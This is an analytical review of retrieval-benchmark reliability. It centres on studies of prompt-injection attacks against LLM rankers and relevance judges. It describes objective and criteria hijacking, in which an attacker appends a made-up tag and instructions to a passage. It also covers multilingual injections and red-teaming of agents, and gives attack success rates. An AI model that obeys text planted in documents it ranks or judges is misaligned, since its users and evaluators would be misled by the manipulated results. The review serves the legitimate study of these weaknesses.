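The researchers released their cleaned and rejudged collection as Touché 2020 v3, in the code repository for *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*. It is now one of ten English retrieval tasks in the second version of MTEB, a widely used benchmark, according to *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong* (2026). *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) reports scores of only 0.39 to 0.49 on v3 for six retrieval models built from language models. The older models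 in the 2024 study reached 0.65 to 0.72 after the rejudging. The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. A more plausible explanation is that good documents they find count as irrelevant again, because the annotators labelled only what six particular systems had retrieved.

A rule of thumb in *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a test collection for search in several languages, also suggests that many relevant documents in Touché remain unlabelled. If more than about 20% of the judged documents for a query are relevant, assessors have probably missed other relevant ones. In Touché 2020, an average of 42% of the judged documents per query were relevant before the rejudging and 60% after it.

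A neural model comes out ahead in one result. On HAKARI-Bench's *NanoMTEB-v2 / touche2020_v3*, which uses 10,000 documents from v3, a small dense model scores 0.881 and BM25 scores 0.842. This version is much easier because it keeps nearly all the known relevant documents but only about 3% of the collection. It also leaves out most of the unjudged documents that could have lowered the dense model's score. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) reports that overall model rankings on its small datasets closely match those on the full benchmarks, with a correlation above 0.97. That supports relying on averages over many datasets, but it is weak evidence about two close scores on a single one.

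### Missing and disputed labels in other test sets

The problem is common in recent test sets too. For *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o relabel the top 50 results for each query in a medical benchmark. It marked an average of 9.11 documents per query as relevant, compared with 0.81 in the original labels. In conversational search, *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines cases where the labels wrongly indicate that a system found no answer. With one strong system, the paper attributes 41% of these cases to documents meant to be tempting wrong answers to the same question.

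Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured how missing labels can affect a comparison of retrieval systems. They ran 11 systems on four test sets and had GPT-4.1 label everything the systems found. Then, for each family of models in turn, they counted documents as irrelevant if only that family had found them. On a collection of COVID-19 research, this lowered scores by up to 0.055 and reversed the order of a pair of systems ten times. On Natural Questions, where the families' results overlapped more, no systems changed order.

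Assessors also disagree about the documents they do judge. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had two new people per query rejudge passages from the 2019 TREC collection. Agreement was low, with an overlap of 0.15 compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies of other collections. The systems still ranked in much the same order (a correlation of 0.897), although some rankers built on or trained from commercial language models dropped noticeably. By scoring the human annotators as if they were search systems, the researchers estimated a practical ceiling of about 0.81. The best rankers already score 0.78 to 0.80, so further gains on this collection may only reflect a closer fit to the original assessors' opinions.

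### Filling the gaps with language models

Language models can supply missing labels cheaply, and an early simulation was encouraging. Upadhyay and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the relevant labels from three TREC collections. Counting the deleted documents as irrelevant gave system rankings that correlated with the originals at only 0.51 to 0.72, but labels from GPT-3.5 raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.93. Real gaps, however, are concentrated in the results of systems unlike those that contributed to the pool, rather than spread at random.

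Language models also tend to overrate relevance. When Ban and colleagues compared a single Llama 3.3 judge with expert labels, it recognised 97.5% of the relevant passages but rejected only 50.2% of the irrelevant ones. Their debate method rejected 91.9% of the irrelevant passages and left 3.5% of cases to humans. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also describes overrating on TREC data. In Nelson and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's labels raised average nDCG by 0.1% to 51%, depending on the dataset, though some of the increase may come from relevant documents that the human labels missed.

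If the same generous judge labels every document, the systems can still rank in much the same order as they would under human labels. Nelson and colleagues' rankings by nDCG@10 correlated with those from human labels at 0.69 to 0.95. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian Portuguese test set, concludes that such labels may be good enough to compare systems by nDCG@10 but not by the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Mixing them with stricter human labels is riskier, because the system with the most unjudged documents then receives the most generous grades. On Touché 2020, this would have favoured the neural models over BM25.

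The judge may also be biased towards systems like itself. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that LLM judges favour rankers that use language models. For *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), researchers used an LLM judge to rerank the results of systems from a 2024 TREC track, then scored the reranked results with the same judge. The scores were higher than those based on human labels, and no longer agreed with them about which of the top systems was better. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) warns that training systems on one model's labels and testing them on labels from language models could reinforce such biases.

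*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* also notes that text planted in a document can manipulate LLM judges. In attack experiments, researchers who use these judges to fill in missing labels should therefore show them the original document, without the attacker's text.

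## The 2025 ranker study and its argument from alternative attacks

Researchers tested whether flawed data explained the low scores on Touché 2020 by correcting the data. Qian and colleagues faced a similar question about their attacks on LLM rankers, but they answered it by changing the attack. One small model almost always resisted criteria hijacking but almost never resisted objective hijacking. They concluded from this that the weakness is a fundamental property of language models rather than an artifact of the dataset. The contrast shows that the model was easy to manipulate on these passages. It is much weaker evidence about whether the passages contributed to the weakness, because both attacks used the same collections.

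### How the researchers set up the attacks

Qian and colleagues presented the study in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They report results for eight models: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, two of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

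The 2025 study ran about 4,096 trials for each combination of model, attack, ranking method and year, using passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks. Each 2019 query appears in roughly 95 trials and each 2020 query in roughly 76. Yin and colleagues, who reran the experiment with the released code, report that the code also presents every pair of passages in both orders. Many trials therefore share a query, a passage or both, so the success rates are less precise than they would be with 4,096 independent trials.

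In both attacks, the attacker adds a made-up tag to one passage, followed by a few sentences addressed to the model. In objective hijacking, the attacker asks the model to name the tagged passage, and in criteria hijacking, to judge relevance by the tag. Objective hijacking adds about 40 words and criteria hijacking about 35. An average MS MARCO passage has 56 words, so the attacker typically writes about 40% of an attacked passage.

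Descriptions of how the researchers chose the passages to attack differ somewhat. According to the paper's appendix, they paired a grade 3 passage with a lower-graded one and attacked the lower-graded one. In listwise ranking they attacked the worst of four passages, and in setwise ranking they attacked every grade 0 passage among the top 100 at once. Yin and colleagues say that the code attacks one passage per trial, chosen from those the model did not choose in the clean run.

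The pairwise results fit the second description better. GPT-4.1-mini switched to the attacked passage in all 4,096 criteria-hijacking trials on the 2019 data, so it must never have chosen that passage in the clean run. If the researchers had always attacked the lower-graded passage, the model would have had to agree with the human assessors on every clean pair, which is hard to believe.

The difference matters most for setwise ranking. If the researchers attacked all the grade 0 passages at once, a set of four could contain two or three attacked passages, and a model choosing at random would often pick one, which would count as a successful attack. With one attacked passage per set, this would happen 25% of the time.

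### Success rates by ranking method

The table gives the attack success rates on the 2019 passages, in percent.

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, objective | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.83 | 3.05 | 92.14 | 69.36 | 16.26 | 28.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.36 | 26.78 | 71.63 | 61.72 | 20.04 | 28.64 |
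| Qwen3-14B | 85.25 | 98.17 | 91.29 | 96.86 | 49.06 | 92.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.44 | 95.09 | 92.13 | 96.69 | 51.98 | 97.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.05 | 91.58 | 95.60 | 91.18 | 45.25 | 96.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.56 | 71.00 | 97.73 | 91.35 | 94.92 | 97.61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.00 | 99.95 | 97.15 | 99.90 | 78.95 | 99.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.02 | 100.00 | 98.31 | 99.98 | 59.25 | 99.88 |

The 2020 results are similar, with none of the 48 rates differing by more than about 7 points. A few odd queries in one year are therefore unlikely to explain the results. But both years use the same passage collection and grading scale, so a flaw throughout the collection would affect both sets of results.

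Objective hijacking works well in pairwise ranking but less well in listwise ranking, where criteria hijacking usually does better. Qian and colleagues conclude that each ranking method has its own pattern of vulnerability. But the low listwise rates for objective hijacking are at least as likely to be a protocol artifact, because the attack's published wording assumes a choice between two passages, and Yin and colleagues later found an error in the version used for lists.

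Some of the low rates are also hard to interpret. If an attack confused a model into ordering four passages at random, the attacked passage would come first 25% of the time. The two smallest Qwen3 models put it first in 16 to 29% of listwise trials, so we can't tell whether they sometimes obeyed the injection or were only confused by it. Most of the pairwise success rates are far above the 50% that random answers would produce.

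The number of valid trials also varies. Every pairwise rate is based on 4,096 trials, but the listwise rates for Gemma-3-27B are based on only 256 for objective hijacking and 293 for criteria hijacking. Every other model has at least 3,463 in every setting. Objective hijacking succeeded in 243 of Gemma's 256 valid trials, which gives the 94.92% in the table. If the researchers attempted 4,096 trials here too, the success rate over all of them could be anywhere from 6% to nearly 100%, depending on what the unreadable answers would have been. Yin and colleagues later obtained more than 3,800 valid answers from the same model for each attack, with similar success rates.

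Qian and colleagues also tested whether the injection has to come at the end of the passage by moving criteria hijacking to the beginning for four models. Success rates stayed above 90% in listwise ranking, but in pairwise ranking Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 95.09% to 58.79%. The researchers concluded that position doesn't matter, but it mattered considerably for at least one model.

### What the second attack establishes

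Qian and colleagues base their argument against dataset artifacts on Qwen3-1.7B's results in pairwise ranking. On the 2019 passages, criteria hijacking changed the model's choice in 125 of 4,096 trials (3.05%), and objective hijacking changed it in 4,089 (99.83%). On the 2020 passages, the rates were 4.32% and 99.93%. They reason that if even the model in the most resistant combination of model and attack is vulnerable to another attack, the weakness must lie in how language models make decisions, "rather than implementation-specific weaknesses or dataset artifacts".

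They are right that the 3.05% was not a sign of robustness. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers learned to distrust such results years ago. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is secure only if no attack can defeat it. A failed attack proves little, since the attacker may have made a fixable mistake or chosen the wrong method.

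Many attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the pixels would affect its answer. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attacker without making the model more accurate on altered images. A gradient attack then fails, but an attack that uses only the model's answers may still succeed.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as safe only if the model withstands every attack on it. For $N$ inputs $x$ and a set of attacks $a$, this gives

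$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a} c(a, x)$$

where $c(a,x)$ is 1 if the model withstands attack $a$ on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. If both attacks used the same 4,096 pairs, Qwen3-1.7B withstood both on at most seven of them, so its robustness is below 0.2%. Averaging the two success rates would give 51%, which suggests a half-resistant model and describes its behaviour under neither attack.

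A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows how much a new attack can change the result. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack hijacked an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of trials. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded in 81%. They developed the attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measured success on others, so the higher rate was not limited to the tasks used to refine the attacks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

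Qian and colleagues changed the attack but kept the passages, so their comparison is a poor test of whether the passages inflated the results. Suppose an injection works only if it makes up at least a quarter of the text. Both attacks would then work on a 56-word passage, where they make up about 43% and 38% of the text, and fail in a 290-word document, where they make up about 13% and 10%. A researcher who tried both only on short passages might conclude that passage length didn't matter.

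We would expect the second attack to succeed often whether the model is vulnerable on any kind of text or only on short passages, so its high success rate gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Researchers have to run the same attack on different documents to distinguish the two, as Yin and colleagues later did.

The two attacks are also rather alike, and Carlini and colleagues warn that adding nearly identical attacks to a test is of little use. Objective and criteria hijacking use different instructions, but the tag and the position in the passage are the same, and both instruct the model directly. If some feature of the ranking prompt makes models unusually likely to follow such instructions, it could make both attacks more successful.

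Comparing the three ranking methods is better evidence against "implementation-specific weaknesses", because the question and the form of the answer differ between methods. Criteria hijacking succeeded against several models in more than 90% of trials with all three methods. For those models, a quirk of the pairwise prompt can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison also used passages from the same collection.

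### What the failed attack can rule out

The 3.05% result is more useful than the 99.83% result for ruling out artifacts. Qian and colleagues don't use it this way, so the reasoning below is an inference from their published figures.

Suppose that adding any text of this kind to a passage, whatever it said, made Qwen3-1.7B switch to that passage in some share of trials. Criteria hijacking adds text of similar length in the same place, so it should cause those switches too. It caused switches in only 3.05% of trials. If mere insertion explains no more than that, the particular instructions in objective hijacking account for at least

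$$99.83 - 3.05 = 96.78 \text{ percentage points},$$

or 3,964 of the 4,096 trials.

Near-duplicates and close pairs can't explain many of the switches either. If many pairs had been so evenly matched that any disturbance would reverse the model's choice, criteria hijacking should have reversed them too. Random variation between runs would also have affected both attacks, so it can't explain many of the switches.

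This reasoning has two weak points. The text of the criteria attack might have made the passage look less relevant, perhaps because instructions to an assistant have nothing to do with the query, and so prevented some switches that neutral text would have caused. The model might also have strongly preferred the first or second position in pairwise ranking, which would make its choices hard to change with anything weaker than a direct order. In that case, the 3.05% would still be an upper limit on the effect of inserting text, but it would be little evidence of how the model judges relevance.

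The model also cannot simply have been unable to understand criteria hijacking, because the same attack succeeded in 69.36% of setwise trials. Random choices would produce only 25% if each set contained one attacked passage. The attack's success evidently depends on how the researcher poses the ranking question, as well as on the model and the passages.

The limit also applies only to Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-8B, the less successful pairwise attack changed 26.78% of choices, so mere insertion could explain up to about a quarter of them. The corresponding figure is 71% for Gemma-3-27B and at least 85% for the remaining five models. Both attacks nearly always worked on GPT-4.1-mini, so there is no failed attack to compare with. The published figures therefore do the least to rule out this explanation for the models that Qian and colleagues describe as the most vulnerable.

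Rates close to 100% rule out guessing, which would change only half of the choices, but not a consistent preference for longer passages or for passages that contain certain words. A placebo injection would help test for such preferences. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend an equivalent check, adding random noise of the same size as the attack and confirming that it causes fewer errors.

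Even for Qwen3-1.7B, the limit shows only that the passages were not so fragile that any added text would change the model's choice. Short passages could still make an effective instruction more effective, and the 99.83% might be lower on longer documents.

### Attacks in other languages and without instructions

An attack that gives the model no instructions would be a more distinct alternative. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tests one such attack and reports that inserting unrelated content into passages can mislead retrievers, rerankers and LLM judges. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, 2026) describes another, which uses an automated search to find natural-sounding text that raises a document's rank.

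In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with and without instructions on the same task. They had two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, judge the relevance of passages from the 2022 TREC Deep Learning track. They inserted either an instruction or a phrase from the query into these passages, in each of eight languages. The table gives the false-positive rate (in percent), which reflects how often a model rates a passage higher than human assessors did.

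| Language of the inserted text | GPT-OSS, query phrase | GPT-OSS, instruction | Qwen3, query phrase | Qwen3, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| English | 27 | 69 | 38 | 54 |
| Russian | 30 | 38 | 35 | 62 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 28 | 36 | 54 |
| Hebrew | 27 | 28 | 34 | 51 |
| Arabic | 28 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Thai | 30 | 22 | 35 | 43 |
| Swahili | 26 | 18 | 30 | 35 |
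| Irish | 25 | 21 | 31 | 31 |

The first row gives the false-positive rates without an attack, which are the baseline for the other rows. GPT-OSS had a rate of 22% without an attack and 31% with the Vietnamese query phrase, so the phrase added only 9 points. Query phrases raised the rate in every language, by 3 to 9 points for GPT-OSS and by 4 to 12 for Qwen3. The effect of instructions varied much more by language. They added 47 points for GPT-OSS in English but nothing in Thai, Swahili or Irish.

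Vo and colleagues conclude that injections in other languages consistently raise the false-positive rate. That conclusion is too strong for instructions given to GPT-OSS. Small differences also call for caution, because the paper's text gives baselines of 19% and 23%, three points below those in its table. The Swahili result of 18% is probably best read as no effect.

The failed instructions are informative for the same reason as Qwen3-1.7B's 3.05%. Thai, Swahili and Irish instructions also added text to the passages, but GPT-OSS did not overrate those passages more often. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 47-point increase with English instructions. However, foreign text might make a judge rate a passage lower, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison between the two hijacks.

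GPT-OSS may still be vulnerable to instructions in Thai. The Thai query phrase raised its false-positive rate by 8 points, and a better-worded Thai instruction might also work. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.0, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers translated attacks developed in English into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the attacks, especially the strongest ones, but made some of the weaker ones more effective. A translated attack may fail only because it has lost the exact wording that worked on the model.

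Vo and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model removes suspected injections before the judge reads the passage. The filter reduced GPT-OSS's false-positive rate for English instructions from 69% to 25%. The standard version usually missed query phrases because they don't look like attacks. A modified version caught nearly all of them but missed some reworded queries. Even with the filter, Qwen3 had a false-positive rate of 35% for passages with irrelevant but natural-looking English text, compared with 26% for clean passages. Testing only against instructions would have made the filter seem much more effective than it was.

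These experiments are good evidence that relevance judges have more than one weakness. They are weaker evidence against a dataset artifact, because all the reported false-positive rates come from the 2022 passages. The task also differs from ranking, since a judge that overrates a single passage would not necessarily prefer it to a better one, so the results can't be combined directly with those for rankers.

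### Web pages and the claim that stronger models are more vulnerable

Qian and colleagues did run one small test on documents from outside TREC. They chose ten queries on topics such as phones, share prices and travel, and took Google's top ten pages for each. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B ranked the pages by pairwise comparison, using eleven different ranking prompts. The researchers then added an injection to the end of the page the model had ranked last. They call the attack "shift definition", which appears to be an earlier name for criteria hijacking.

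A page in last place can rise by at most nine places. Averaged over the eleven prompts, the attacked page rose 3.5 places with the 8B model and 1.5 with the 70B model. The larger model was more resistant to the attack with every prompt, although the prompts shared the same few queries and so are not eleven independent tests. Yin and colleagues point out that this result contradicts the study's main claim that stronger models are more vulnerable.

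The larger model's averages are all multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that they cover eight queries instead of ten. Two more queries could not have reversed the overall comparison. Even if the attacked page had risen all nine places in both, the larger model's average would have been only about 3.0.

On TREC passages, the larger of the two models looked more vulnerable instead, so which one looks more vulnerable depends on the test. When Qian and colleagues put an injection into every grade 0 passage among the top 100, nDCG@10 (times 100) on the 2019 data fell from 69.3 to 10.5 for the 8B model and from 74.3 to 7.4 for the 70B model.

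Qian and colleagues regard the web-page test as further confirmation of their findings, but its results are much milder than those of the main experiment. If the injected page had won all its comparisons, it would have risen nine places. One possible reason for the milder results is that full web pages are much longer than TREC passages. The software may also have cut off the ends of long pages, where the injection was. The test can't settle the matter because it also differs from the main experiment in its models, attack wording and measure of success, among other things. Still, if short passages had inflated the main results, we would expect a smaller effect on web pages.

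The main results don't consistently support the claim about stronger models either. In pairwise ranking, criteria hijacking succeeds much more often on Qwen3-14B than on Qwen3-1.7B, but objective hijacking succeeds less often (85.25% compared with 99.83%). Criteria hijacking also succeeds less often on Gemma-3-27B (71.00%) than on Gemma-3-12B (91.58%).

A much larger test of AI agents, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also found no consistent relationship between capability and vulnerability. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded on every model, but the number of successes varied sharply. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was much less common. An attack's success on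 a less resistant model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on a more resistant one, and an attack that fails on a resistant model may still threaten others.

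## The 2026 replication and its argument from agreement across datasets

Qian and colleagues had changed the attack but hardly changed the documents. In 2026, Yin and colleagues reran the original experiment and tried the same two attacks on four other collections. They found that the models most easily manipulated on the TREC passages were also the most easily manipulated on the other collections, and concluded that vulnerability depends mainly on the model and secondarily on the dataset.

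Their results make it unlikely that a flaw peculiar to the TREC passages produced the high success rates. But the correlation between datasets, which they emphasise, is not the best evidence for this, because it would have been just as high if the TREC passages had doubled every model's success rate.

### What the rerun reproduced

The search conference SIGIR accepted the study for its 2026 reproducibility track, according to *LLM-Ranker-Attack*, ielab's repository for the study's code. Yin and colleagues started from the original code and used the same eight models, two attacks and three ranking methods. They could not match the original setup exactly, because they ran a newer version of the software that serves the models and had to choose serving settings that the original paper does not specify.

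Most of the results were close to the originals. On the 2019 passages, the new success rates differ from the old ones by an average of about 2 points in pairwise ranking, 3 to 6 in setwise and 4 to 10 in listwise, depending on the attack. Across both years, 19 of the 96 rates differ by at least 10 points, and all 19 involve either one of the two smallest Qwen3 models or the listwise version of objective hijacking. The table shows the six largest gaps, in percent.

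| Model, ranking method and attack | 2019, original | 2019, rerun | 2020, original | 2020, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, listwise, objective | 78.95 | 54.64 | 79.24 | 53.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, setwise, criteria | 61.72 | 83.79 | 57.84 | 82.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, setwise, objective | 92.14 | 73.03 | 91.01 | 71.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, listwise, objective | 59.25 | 40.35 | 57.65 | 38.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, pairwise, criteria | 26.78 | 8.03 | 27.98 | 10.64 |
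| Qwen3-8B, setwise, objective | 71.63 | 87.20 | 67.76 | 84.10 |

These gaps are probably not due to chance, because they are about the same size in both years. Yin and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 gaps to differences in the computing environment that they could not reconstruct. If they are right, the Qwen3 gaps are a protocol artifact that comparing the two TREC years would not have revealed. For Qwen3-8B under criteria hijacking in pairwise ranking, the original study measured 27% and 28% and the rerun measured 8% and 11%, so either team could have taken the agreement between its own two years as confirmation of its results.

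Yin and colleagues found that an error in the original text of the listwise objective hijacking attack led models to write invalid rankings, so they consulted Qian and colleagues and used a corrected text. The correction did not make the attack more effective overall. Its success rate on the 2019 passages, averaged over the eight models, was 52% in the original study and 49% in the rerun. The error therefore doesn't explain why objective hijacking works less well on lists, although a text written specifically for lists might still do better. Most of the original listwise trials had readable answers, so the published figures may come from a different version of the text. Yin and colleagues excluded listwise objective hijacking from most of their later analyses.

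Unreadable answers are also unlikely to explain the largest gap. Llama-3.3-70B gave a readable ranking in 3,482 of the original 2019 trials and 2,919 of the new ones. If each team attempted 4,096 trials, the success rate over all of them was between 67% and 82% in the original study and between 39% and 68% in the rerun. These ranges barely overlap, so the two rates could match only if nearly all the unreadable answers would have been failures in the original study and successes in the rerun.

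### Four more collections

The four additional collections come from BEIR. TREC-COVID tests searches of biomedical research, SciFact tests scientific claim checking, and DBpedia tests searches for entities such as people or places. The fourth, Touché 2020, has missing relevance labels, but they matter less here than in the comparison with BM25 because an attack can succeed whatever the attacked document's relevance grade. The software cut off documents only after 8,000 tokens, so an injection at the end of a typical long document still reached the model.

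The models' success rates in the two TREC years had an average correlation of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The correlation between success rates on the TREC and BEIR sets was 0.969. If the two sets of rates were unrelated, the probability of a correlation at least this strong (the p-value) would be 0.0003. Squaring this correlation gives about 0.94, and Yin and colleagues infer that the TREC results alone can predict about 94% of the variance in success rates on BEIR.

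That 94% describes differences between models. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's vulnerability that comes from the model rather than the documents, but a correlation can't measure that share.

### What the correlation leaves out

Medical researchers have long made a similar mistake when comparing instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94. But for any one person, the smaller meter could plausibly read up to 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use.

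A constant multiple doesn't affect the correlation. Bland and Altman give the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double thickness of fat. If we halve each reading to get a single thickness, the halved readings correlate perfectly with the originals, although each differs from its original.

The same would be true of attack success rates. If the short TREC passages doubled every model's rate, models with rates of 90%, 60% and 30% on TREC would have rates of 45%, 30% and 15% on longer documents, and the correlation between the two sets of rates would be exactly 1.

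We can see what is missing by splitting the success rate $y_{md}$ of model $m$ on dataset $d$ into four parts:

$$y_{md} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{md}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how much more or less vulnerable a model is than average, $\beta_d$ is how much a dataset raises or lowers the rate for every model, and $\gamma_{md}$ is the effect specific to one model on one dataset. A high correlation between two datasets shows that $\gamma_{md}$ is small compared with the differences between models. It gives no information about $\beta_d$, because adding the same amount to every model's rate leaves the correlation unchanged. A dataset artifact that makes all models look more vulnerable would be part of $\beta_d$.

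For example, the original study's eight rates of criteria hijacking in pairwise ranking on the 2019 passages correlate at 0.99 with the rerun's eight rates. But the original rate for Qwen3-8B was more than three times the new one.

Yin and colleagues plotted the attack success rate for each model on BEIR against the rate on TREC, and every model fell slightly below the line where the two are equal. The attacks therefore worked nearly as well on the new documents. This suggests that the TREC passages did not cause most of the effect. It is better evidence than the correlation, because the rates would not be so close if those passages had doubled them.

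However, an average over four collections can hide differences between them. DBpedia had higher success rates than the TREC sets, so the other three collections must have had a lower average than all four together. For example, if DBpedia were 3 points above TREC and the average of all four were 3 points below TREC, the other three would average 5 points below TREC.

### A correlation based on seven models

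Yin and colleagues do not state how many models they used to calculate the correlation of 0.969, but we can work it out from the p-value. The standard test converts a correlation $r$ among $n$ models into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For $r = 0.969$, the p-value is 0.0014 with six models, 0.0003 with seven and 0.00007 with eight. The correlation must therefore cover seven models, which is half of the 14 that the researchers list for the study.

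The estimate is imprecise because there are so few models. A 95% confidence interval is usually calculated by first transforming $r$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which is 2.076 here and has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3} = 0.5$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives an interval from 0.80 to 0.996. At the lower end, TREC rates would account for 64% of the variance in BEIR rates, compared with 94% at the estimated $r$.

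Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent, and models from the same developer share much of their training. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and resampled whole model families to account for this in their intervals. With seven models, there would be only a few families to resample.

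The correlation also depends on which models are included. Suppose three models have success rates of 85%, 90% and 95% on one dataset, and 90%, 85% and 95% on another. The correlation is 0.5. If we add a fourth model with a rate of 3% on both, the correlation rises to 0.996, although we have learned nothing new about the first three. Bland and Altman found a milder version of this effect in their breathing data. The correlation was 0.88 for people with low readings and 0.90 for those with high readings, but 0.94 for everyone together.

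Agreement between language model benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) reports that the agreement between a popular leaderboard and three other benchmarks varies with whether the comparison covers the top 5, 10 or 15 models. In *BenchScope* (2026), 6 of 15 pairs of benchmarks had clearly negative correlations among 188 well-known models, but all 15 had positive correlations among the full set of 4,576, largely because the two groups had different mixes of model sizes. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when estimating agreement between benchmarks, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models they include.

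The true correlation may still be high. Even 0.80 would be strong, and it would support the modest conclusion that some models are consistently easier to manipulate than others under this procedure.

### What the six test sets share

The two TREC years use the same passages, so they are closer to one dataset than two. Their correlation of 0.995 is good evidence only that the results don't depend on the particular queries.

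The BEIR sets are more independent because they have their own documents, queries and relevance judgments. A flaw confined to the TREC passages could not raise success rates on biomedical papers or debate arguments. Including them is the main advantage of the 2026 study over the 2025 study, which used documents from outside TREC only in a small test on web pages.

But Yin and colleagues used the same two attack texts on all six test sets, with the same rules for building trials, choosing which document to attack and excluding answers. They did not run a placebo injection on any of them. If one of these choices inflated the success rate on every set, its effect would be part of $\mu$ in the equation above, and neither the correlation nor the comparison of rates could reveal it.

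Desai and colleagues show that benchmarks can agree because they use the same method. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or refusal, and by how each scores answers. They used both groupings to predict how strongly two benchmarks' model rankings would correlate. The scoring method was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for the concept. Similarly, tests of gender and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks.

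These experiments show that consistent rankings of models can come from the way researchers test them. They are not attack experiments, so they don't show that the procedure inflated the ranker results.

The 2026 results themselves suggest that "model property" is too simple a description. On the 2019 passages, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate ranged from 3% to almost 100%, depending on the attack and the ranking method. Switching to the 2020 passages never changed its rate by more than 3 points. The injection's position can matter too. Under criteria hijacking in pairwise ranking, Qwen3-32B's rate was 95% with the injection at the end of the passage and 58% at the beginning, nearly the same drop as in the original study. More accurately, vulnerability depends on the combination of model, attack and ranking method, and the combinations Yin and colleagues tested behave similarly on different documents.

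Model size also doesn't reliably predict vulnerability. Yin and colleagues say that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and this holds fairly well for Gemma 3. But in pairwise ranking, criteria hijacking succeeded in 75% of trials against the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and in 3% against the next size up.

### Document length and relevance grades

Success rates were similar overall, but Yin and colleagues found some differences between the collections, which they attribute mainly to document length and the number of relevance grades. The table lists the collections by document length, shortest first. The third column is based on the assumption that objective hijacking adds about 42 words to a document of average length, and the last column comes from the settings in ielab's code.

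| Collection | Average length in words | Share written by the attacker | Relevance grades listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 49.7 | 46% | 3 |
| TREC passages | 56.0 | 43% | 4 |
| TREC-COVID | 160.8 | 21% | 4 |
| SciFact | 213.6 | 16% | 2 |
| Touché 2020 | 292.4 | 13% | 6 |

Success rates were highest on DBpedia and generally next highest on the TREC passages, followed by TREC-COVID, Touché 2020 and SciFact. This is the order of length, except that SciFact and Touché are swapped. A random order would match the order of length at least this closely about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). That is some evidence of a length effect, but the collections also differ in subject, writing style and type of query.

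The same data suggest that the effect is moderate. The attacker writes nearly half of an attacked DBpedia entry but only about an eighth of an average Touché argument. If injections worked only when they made up at least a quarter of the text, we would expect the attacks to fail on most documents in TREC-COVID, SciFact and Touché. The average for the four BEIR collections would then have to be well below the TREC average, but it is only slightly below.

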